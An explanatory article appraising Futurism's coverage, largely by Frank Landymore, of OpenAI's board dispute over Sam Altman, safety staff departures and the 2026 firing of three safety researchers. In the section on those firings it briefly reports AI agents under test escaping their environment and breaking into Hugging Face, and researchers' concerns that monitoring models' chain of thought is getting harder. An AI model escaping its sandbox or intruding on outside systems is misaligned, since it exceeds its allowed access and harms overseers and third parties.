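# Frank Landymore's Futurism coverage of OpenAI's safety departures and governance disputes

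## Who Frank Landymore is and how Futurism covers OpenAI

Frank Landymore is a contributing writer at Futurism, a science and technology news site based in New York. His subjects include OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Several of the company's safety researchers quit in 2024. In 2026, the company fired three more, and a legal fight over its origins as a charity reached court. Futurism covered these events mostly in short articles that relay other outlets' findings or insiders' public statements.

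Those articles portray OpenAI harshly. Former staff accuse the company of putting products and money ahead of safety, and Futurism's writers mostly side with them. The evidence varies a lot between articles, so some deserve more belief than others. Several of the best-known Futurism pieces on OpenAI are by Landymore's colleagues, so it helps to know who wrote each one.

In his author page biography, Landymore names his main interests as the regulation of new technology and the "esoteric ideologies of Silicon Valley executives", and mentions a fondness for astrophysics and quantum computing. He seems to have covered science first. The seven oldest items in his archive, on the last page of Futurism's *More from Frank Landymore*, date from around the middle of 2022 and include stories on new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, a battery made of sand, and clouds on Mars. Only one of them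 is in the site's AI category. His interest in what executives believe shows in both his recent work and his OpenAI coverage. *Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming of Humans* (Landymore, 2026) relays the historian Jill Lepore's warning about the future that tech elites are building, and one of his OpenAI articles is essentially a portrait of Altman's character.

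### The CNET story

The first piece Landymore lists in his own account of his career is a January 2023 article about CNET, a large technology news site. CNET had begun publishing AI-written articles on personal finance the previous November under the byline "CNET Money Staff". *CNET is using AI to write stories* (Roush, 2023) quoted Landymore's explanation that few readers would have noticed because they had to click on the byline to learn that "automation technology" had produced the text.

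Gael Breton, an online marketer, probably discovered the articles, and Landymore turned Breton's tweet about them into a news story. Landymore's original article credits Breton, in a passage that Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI* reproduces, and Gizmodo credited both. Landymore's biography, however, says he broke the story, and Harrison Dupré likewise wrote a week later, in *After Scandal, CNET Adds Strange Disclaimer to Human-Written Articles About AI*, that Futurism "broke the news". Landymore examined how the byline and the disclosure fitted together, and Futurism put questions to CNET, which did not respond, according to the passage that Boing Boing (2023) quoted. CNET did answer Gizmodo, saying that its money team was trying out the technology.

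The story led CNET to take the word "Staff" out of the byline, a change reported in TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word ‘Staff’ From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories*. TheWrap also pointed out that CNET had carried a disclosure about its automated articles all along. Landymore's word for the practice, "quietly", is therefore a little unkind, though not wrong, because CNET had made no announcement and readers had to click to see the disclosure. The AI articles later turned out, by Landymore's account, to contain factual errors and plagiarism, and that did CNET more damage than the byline.

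Much of the OpenAI coverage works the same way. A Futurism writer picks up someone else's public claim, credits it, adds context and gives it a fairly forceful headline. But the OpenAI claims can be harder to check. A sceptical reader in January 2023 could click the byline on CNET and see the disclosure, while nobody outside OpenAI can look up a conversation between Altman and his board.

### Futurism and its rules

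Futurism grew out of a science page on Reddit. The press release *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University* (Hebert, 2021) gives its founding date as 2014, while Futurism's *About Us* page gives 2017 and mentions a grant from the Knight Foundation. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, bought the site in 2019 and sold it to Recurrent Ventures, a digital media company, in July 2021. In May 2026, Recurrent sold four titles, including *Popular Science*, to the publisher Ziff Davis (Debenedetti, 2026, *Ziff Davis Acquires Business of Home, Domino, Dwell, and Popular Science*). Futurism was not part of that sale, and its pages still carry Recurrent's copyright notice.

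Futurism has a small staff. Its About page lists Jon Christian as executive editor, Victor Tangermann as senior editor, Noor Al-Sibai and Maggie Harrison (now Harrison Dupré) as staff writers, and Landymore as one of two contributors. All four colleagues have also written about the upheavals at OpenAI. The site makes its money from advertising and some commission on products, and its editors say that Recurrent does not interfere with what they publish. They promise readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective" as well as news, so the attitude in the articles is deliberate.

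Under Futurism's *Editorial Standards*, writers generally use on-the-record sources in their own reporting. If they rely on someone who won't go on the record, they explain why that person needs discretion. When citing other people's reporting, writers and editors "work to independently verify" the claims, and they qualify any claim that they can't verify but still think material. An editor handles every piece, and corrections go at the top of the article.

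That is an ambitious promise for a site that depends so heavily on other outlets. A Futurism writer can check a podcast or a post on X in a few minutes, but not what an unnamed OpenAI director told *The New Yorker*, because only the magazine knows who the director is. So in practice the writers mostly rely on the second half of the rule, and they often qualify a claim with a single word. Landymore and Christian write "alleged" and Harrison Dupré writes "reportedly", which a quick reader could easily miss. The standards page also has no rule about headlines, where Futurism's writers most often go further than their evidence.

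### How a short piece comes together

Journalists call a news piece aggregation when it is built mainly on another outlet's reporting or on public posts, with credit and some added comment. Landymore's three-minute article of 9 October 2026 on the three fired researchers is a good example. Landymore (2026), in *Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns...*, starts from an open letter the researchers had published, linking to it and quoting it. The news of the firings comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, and a disputed leak about the design of OpenAI's models comes from *The Information*, a technology news site. The article presents OpenAI's side early and in reasonable detail, but takes it from a statement the company gave to the *Journal*. Landymore contributes the selection, the background on other recent incidents, and the tone. According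 to the line under the headline, a culture of fear is replacing whatever culture of safety OpenAI had.

According to the headline, OpenAI fires "anyone" who warns about what is going on. The article is about three people, and the sentence Landymore quotes from their letter claims only that the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published the same day, gives the number in its headline without attributing a motive to OpenAI.

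Futurism's habit of running headlines stronger than the text they introduce is not limited to one writer. When OpenAI told the public in August 2026 that it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns, Harrison Dupré (2026) covered the news under the headline *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging*, which is distinctly more sinister than the one-line description on the same page. Landymore's (2026) *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath*, published in April, drops the "almost" from its key quotation, in which an OpenAI board member describes "almost a sociopathic lack of concern".

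The company's reply is the part of these articles most likely to be missing. Christian's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Flames Company for Axing Team...* has none. It covers the end of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people and dissolved in May 2024. The article quotes the departing co-leader, Jan Leike, at length on how products had pushed safety aside. Where a response might go, Christian writes that OpenAI "for its part" had been busy doing exactly that, and describes the product it showed off that week. It's a good joke, but it leaves the reader with only one side of the dispute.

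At a minimum, a piece like this can establish that a particular person or outlet made a particular claim, in roughly these words, at roughly this time. That is useful, especially when the article links to the original. What else it can establish depends almost entirely on its source. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* relies on a podcast in which William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, explains his resignation under his own name. Saunders knows his own reasons for leaving best, but his view that the company put products first is a judgement, though an informed one. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting...* (2026) has stronger evidence, the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It takes that testimony from a report in *The Verge*, though, so Murati's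 words reach readers through two outlets. For the anonymous board member in the April article, readers have to trust *The New Yorker*, and Landymore's retelling gives them no extra reason to.

Retelling can also make weak evidence look like a lot of evidence. Harrison Dupré's article on Murati cites the same *New Yorker* investigation that Landymore had written up a month before. A reader of both might count three separate reports of Altman's alleged dishonesty, although the two articles add only Murati's testimony to the magazine's reporting. Retelling can introduce small errors too. Tangermann calls Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, the leader of the Superalignment team, but according to the company announcement that Christian quotes, Sutskever and Leike led it together. That error is harmless, but writers make such mistakes when they summarise quickly, so the original is worth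 checking wherever the exact wording matters.

### The main pieces and their authors

Two of the articles below carry Landymore's byline. His archive has 37 pages, so he may well have written others on the same events. Harrison Dupré linked to three of the articles in May 2026 without naming their authors.

| Piece | Date | Author | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on Altman's firing | Not confirmed | Jon Christian | Not confirmed |
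| Report on Murati as interim chief executive | Not confirmed | Unknown | Not confirmed |
| Report on the silence of Helen Toner, a director who voted to fire Altman | Not confirmed | Noor Al-Sibai | Not confirmed |
| Report on the end of the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Christian | *Wired*, Leike's posts on X, *Vox* |
| Report on Saunders's resignation | Mid-2024 | Tangermann | Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, *Business Insider* |
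| Report on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit roots | Not confirmed | Unknown | Not confirmed |
| "Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath" | 6 April 2026 | Landymore | *The New Yorker* |
| Report on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI | Not confirmed | Unknown | Not confirmed |
| Report on Murati's testimony | 7 May 2026 | Harrison Dupré | Murati's deposition, via *The Verge* |
| Report on the three fired researchers | 9 October 2026 | Landymore | The researchers' open letter, *Wall Street Journal*, *The Information* |

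### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

Nearly all of these articles assume that the reader knows how OpenAI was governed at the time of the firing. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, would benefit all of humanity. Research was very expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and its mission was supposed to come before investors' profits, as 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) explains in an account for Chinese business readers that draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. A handful of directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, whatever its investors thought. To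 use that power sensibly, they had to know what the company was doing, and they depended on Altman for much of that information. When they fired him in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, the board agreed to let him return. OpenAI changed this structure in October 2025.

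## Accounts from the board and insiders: Altman's firing and return

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The one reason they gave in their announcement was that his lack of candour had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and made Mira Murati interim chief executive.

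Murati held the job for two days and spent them trying to get Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced her on 19 November. By the next day, more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Later, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. The staff complained that the directors had produced no evidence against Altman. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

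On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and the software executive Bret Taylor joined him. Sutskever left the company in 2024.

Two of the best-known signatories have since given a reason for signing other than confidence in Altman. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati testified that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Both also testified that Altman had been dishonest.

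### Futurism's first reports and Toner's account

*OpenAI Just Fired Sam Altman, Its Charismatic CEO* drew mainly on the board's announcement, which Christian called "strikingly vague". He noted that Altman and the directors had shown no public sign of friction, and he didn't speculate about why the board fired Altman.

Toner was the first of the four from whom Futurism sought an answer, though only secondhand. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* summarized a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Toner would say only that the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The headline describes her silence fairly but makes the firing sound like her decision alone. The article gives more of an answer than the headline suggests. Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI's safety practices unfavourably with those of Anthropic,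 a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded. Altman confronted her about it and then complained to other directors, which deepened their doubts about him.

Toner said much more in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Whenever they raised a concern, she said, Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation, so it took them a long time to conclude that they couldn't believe him. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to push her off the board.

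Her most important claim about safety was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors had no way to tell how well those processes worked. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* quotes her remarks.

Toner lost the fight and has an obvious interest in justifying it, but other evidence supports parts of her account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board had been extremely concerned about ChatGPT being released without any communication with it, Khaleej Times reported. Zilis isn't neutral, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Musk was suing OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example that is easier to check. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety committee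 OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to release. Toner later found out that the committee had approved only one. The directors also discovered that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, from which he said he did not benefit.

A record of the committee's decision could show that Altman was wrong, but not whether he knew he was wrong, which is the main question in most of the arguments about his honesty.

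### Landymore's portrait of Altman

Landymore's *Inside Sources Say Sam Altman Is a Sociopath* draws almost entirely on "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that *The New Yorker* had just published. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had worked on it for over a year and spoken to more than a hundred people. By Farrow's count, they had talked to Altman himself more than a dozen times. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) called the investigation meticulously researched and sourced. Landymore condensed its more than 16,000 words into a four-minute read.

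These are the people whose accounts of Altman he passes on:

| Person | How readers know of the claim | Claim about Altman |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI board member | Unnamed, told the magazine | Wants to be liked, and barely cares what follows from deceiving people |
| Aaron Swartz, programmer and activist | Named, but died in 2013; a friend recalled his words | "He is a sociopath" |
| A tech executive | Unnamed, told the magazine | Extraordinarily persuasive |
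| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Named; the magazine saw his notes | Denied that a contract undercut a safety promise |
| Microsoft executives | Unnamed, told the magazine | Went back on agreements |
| Sue Yoon, former OpenAI board member | Named, told the magazine | Believes his own sales pitches, but is no villain |

The headline implies that at least two insiders say Altman is a sociopath, but the article doesn't cite two who do. Landymore writes that the board member called him a "literal" sociopath, but the board member qualified the description with "almost". Swartz did use the word, but he wasn't an inside source on OpenAI. He knew Altman from the 2005 class of Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, and died two years before OpenAI was founded. Nobody in the article is making a medical diagnosis.

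The plural in Futurism's headline has some basis in the magazine, though readers of Futurism's article can't see it. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the board member was not the only person to use the word "sociopathic" unprompted, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Yoon, the only person in Futurism's article who speaks to the magazine under her own name, rejects the idea of Altman as a "Machiavellian villain". Farrow leans the same way, and told WNYC Studios that after all his dealings with Altman he saw someone who was starting to reckon with the consequences of being a people pleaser.

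Other outlets covered the same investigation without using the word in their headlines. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) appeared about two hours after Landymore's article, and Gizmodo noted in its headline that the sources were anonymous.

Landymore writes that Altman uses safety as "merely a bargaining chip" to win over worried engineers. His evidence is Amodei's story. In 2019, when Amodei still worked at OpenAI and Microsoft was about to invest a billion dollars, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Altman agreed to the top demand, to preserve a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another company and start helping it if that company came close to AGI. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud. Amodei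 wrote notes about this, which are stronger evidence than memory alone, but he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. Landymore leaves out the magazine's report that Altman doesn't remember the exchange.

One broken promise, even a serious one, doesn't justify Landymore's word "merely". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded to the magazine's reporting by saying that the company's alignment team, which works on keeping AI systems under control, was among its largest research programmes and had some of the most computing power. Mowshowitz accepts that this work is real and useful, but still thinks OpenAI has broken its commitments and has no serious plan for AI much smarter than people. His judgement is harsh, but easier to defend than Landymore's.

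The largest omission in Landymore's Futurism article is the firing. Farrow and Marantz treated it as the key to understanding Altman, and they obtained the memos that Sutskever had compiled for the board. The article mentions neither the memos nor a call after the firing in which the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told Farrow and Marantz's magazine he didn't recall saying it. In a piece about his character, that exchange deserved more space than the Jedi mind tricks.

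The article also includes almost nothing from Altman's side. His only reply in it is a denial of his sister's allegation, made in a lawsuit, that he sexually abused her as a child, which his mother and brothers also deny. Landymore links to a Reuters story about a judge dismissing the suit in March 2026 but doesn't tell readers it was dismissed. He could have left the allegation out, since it has no bearing on what happened at OpenAI.

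A few days later, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman called the magazine's article "incendiary". In the same statement, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he said he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of having handled himself badly in the conflict with the old board, which was an admission of poor management but not of lying.

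Mowshowitz found the investigation mostly fair, but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism and thought some of the framing was more of a gotcha than it needed to be. His complaint carries some weight because he is not sympathetic to Altman and answers the question in the title of the magazine's article with a flat no. The complaint applies more strongly to Landymore, who kept the most damaging quotations and dropped most of the qualifications around them.

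### Why the board fired him

People have explained the firing in terms of safety, honesty and management. The safety explanation came first. Within days, Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI.

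The best evidence against that explanation is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of the new board hired the firm in December 2023, and it interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

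OpenAI has never published a full report on the review, though. The new board, which had taken over as part of Altman's return, commissioned it. Mowshowitz, relying on the magazine's account, calls the investigation "mostly fake" because it looked for little besides possible crimes. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Some board members thought doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

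The WilmerHale review supports Altman less than OpenAI has suggested. ITPro reported that the company pointed to the review when Toner gave her interview. But Toner also blamed a loss of trust, and had dismissed the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' original statement, which complained about Altman's candour, accurately described their reasons for firing him. Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review had found that the old one acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024).

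Concern about Altman's honesty is therefore the best-supported explanation for his firing, and sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit has added to the evidence. Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had compiled a 52-page document for the directors on a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had little to gain from embarrassing the company. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite.

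These witnesses aren't fully independent of each other. Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman for a long time, and both now run their own AI companies. Farrow and Marantz also found no single decisive lie, but many small incidents, such as offering two people the same job, that anyone might dismiss individually. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That explanation is believable for one or two of the incidents, but less so when colleagues who worked with him in different roles describe the same habit.

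Some of the disputed statements were about safety, including those about the GPT-4 approvals. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in India without the joint committee's approval. At the trial, according to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer told an expert witness that he expected to prove Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. That claim carries less weight than the testimony. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct did not help the goal of creating safe AGI. On this evidence, the directors acted because they thought they couldn't oversee safety through a chief executive they didn't believe, rather than in reaction to a dangerous product.

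The management explanation overlaps with the other two. Sutskever and Murati both said Altman set executives against one another, and McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems. But this explanation has limits. Murati testified that Altman created chaos and undermined her as technology chief, yet she still wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification than they had given.

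## Testimony from staff who left or were fired

In July 2023, four months before the board fired Altman, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, a promise its own staff could measure. Researchers in this field test their ideas by training and running models on expensive chips, so how much they can do depends largely on computing power.

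The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned", according to *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). That Friday, Leike gave his reasons on X. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) noted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI moved the about 25 people still on the team to other jobs in the company.

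### The unmet pledge

Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to its 20 percent, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The sources said Murati was one of the executives involved in those decisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

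All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's firing, which left Sutskever without influence. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

The pledge was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether the computing power would come evenly over the four years or mostly in the last one. OpenAI could have argued in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, perhaps by giving the chips to people doing the same research on other teams. But managers who meant to keep the promise had little reason to keep refusing a team so far below its share. The complaint about computing power is the best supported of those from departing safety staff, because it concerns a published number and every source Kahn spoke to agreed on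 the main point.

### Why Leike resigned

In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Flames Company for Axing Team*, Christian wrote that Sutskever's exit prompted Leike to "quit in disgust". But in the posts Christian quotes, Leike says he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had been "struggling for compute" for months. None of the quoted posts mentions Sutskever.

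Sutskever's exit may well have determined when Leike resigned. But Kahn's sources said Sutskever had played no part in running the team since the previous November, so his formal departure changed little about Leike's daily work. "Disgust" is also an odd word for a thread that ended with Leike telling OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change the culture. Christian was right early on the more important point when he read the complaint about computing power as a broken promise, and Kahn's reporting supported that reading within days.

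Christian also wrote that Sutskever had "remained largely mum", but left out what Sutskever said in his farewell post. In that post, Sutskever expressed confidence that the company would make AGI safe and good for people, and praised Altman by name. Readers of the Futurism article could easily assume that both leaders had left for the same reason.

Still, the farewell is weak evidence of what Sutskever thought. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Sutskever's later testimony about Altman's lying is another reason to doubt the praise. Leike criticised the company while the clause was still in its paperwork, which makes his account somewhat more credible.

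Altman and Brockman responded by thanking Leike and promising to keep "elevating" safety work. Kahn wrote that they wanted the company to concentrate more on testing the models it was building than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This disagreement about method may partly explain why a team devoted to future AI had trouble getting the chips OpenAI had promised it, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made the promise.

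### Saunders and the economist

William Saunders had left the Superalignment team before it closed. In the podcast interview that Tangermann wrote up, he said he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. Apollo's engineers had enough backup systems to bring the Apollo 13 crew home, while the *Titanic* had too few lifeboats. Tangermann also included Saunders's qualification to *Business Insider* that he didn't expect zero risk, only "all possible reasonable steps" to prevent it. The analogy contains no facts about OpenAI's safety work that readers could check.

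In late 2025, Landymore wrote *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, which relies on a *Wired* report that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in frustration. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who complained in a parting message that the team was drifting from real research towards acting as the company's propaganda arm. That is a serious accusation, but "hiding the truth" is Landymore's wording. To his credit, he quotes at some length from a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

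Near the end, Landymore writes that Saunders quit because OpenAI put new products ahead of "user safety". Saunders was worried about AI that might surpass human abilities, which is a different problem from the safety of people using ChatGPT. Landymore's account of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, is better supported. Brundage complained when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Earlier that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, had made much the same complaint about research on the risks of AGI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that he blamed the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff.

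### The three researchers OpenAI fired

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later, the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Landymore's *Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns* (2026) came out the next day.

Much of the dispute goes back to July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. The table combines Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, with the posts each of them wrote on X.

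| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Testing models for misalignment; agreeing safeguards with other companies | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He shared no company secrets, and removed sensitive details first |
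| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident |

The letter's one technical argument is about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers watch for dangerous behaviour partly by reading this reasoning. The three say this is getting harder with the newest models, and that companies shouldn't adopt designs that make it harder still. They also want OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

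The former employees argue in their letter that uncertainty silences staff. If conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, they write, then "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees in that position might well keep quiet, whatever the company's reasons for the dismissals. But the letter includes no testimony from current staff that this has happened, and the people who wrote it no longer work there.

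OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of violations but gave no specifics, and didn't link the firings to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused each of them of more than one violation. It also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

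These accounts conflict most directly over Korbak. He says a manager told him in person that the problem was how he dealt with METR, and that he got nothing in writing. A written reason would resolve much of the dispute. OpenAI may have fair grounds for keeping personnel matters private, but while it does, outsiders can't tell whether the violations were serious or, as Balesni claims, a pretext.

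According to Landymore, the company says the researchers shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. This roughly matches the reasons Korbak and Balesni say they heard, but it doesn't fit Wang's case, which was about an executive's inbox.

### "Anyone who warns"

The closest support for Landymore's headline is a post by Wang, which Forlini quotes. Wang warned colleagues that "you could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. According to AP, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Both are accusations about motive, and Wang's is partly a prediction, but neither claims that OpenAI fires everyone who speaks up.

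The letter itself gives good reason to doubt the headline. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer to slow the development of the most advanced AI. If OpenAI were firing anyone who warned of danger, it would have had hundreds of people to fire, and nobody has reported mass firings of the signatories.

The line under Landymore's headline is also wrong in casting doubt on whether OpenAI ever had a culture of safety. Korbak and colleagues say it did, writing that until the week of the firings they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that this was part of what made the company special. They were defending something they thought OpenAI was about to lose, which is a sadder and more believable complaint than the one in the headline.

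Earlier dismissals give the suspicion some support. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. In February 2026 it became public that OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO, citing the *Journal*.

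That makes six people in about two and a half years. In each case OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety views, and the public has had little means of checking it. A company that punished dissent would probably behave this way, but so would one with strict confidentiality rules and many safety staff who talk to outsiders. The record justifies asking OpenAI for its evidence, but it doesn't support a claim about "anyone".

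### How much departures prove

Most safety staff who left OpenAI chose to leave. In August 2024, Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He thought those who left were "individually giving up", but told Goldman that he couldn't speak for all of them.

His figure is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. AI researchers change jobs often, and without knowing how many people left OpenAI's other teams, readers can't tell how unusual the loss was. Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar work, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment work, went to Anthropic and then to Murati's start-up. A move like that could reflect worry about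 OpenAI or a better offer.

Former staff have also tended to offer broad judgements. When Kokotajlo and others went public as whistleblowers in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Many prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, thought at the time that the safety community exaggerated the danger from AGI. If they were right, losing half of the staff who worked on AGI safety would matter less.

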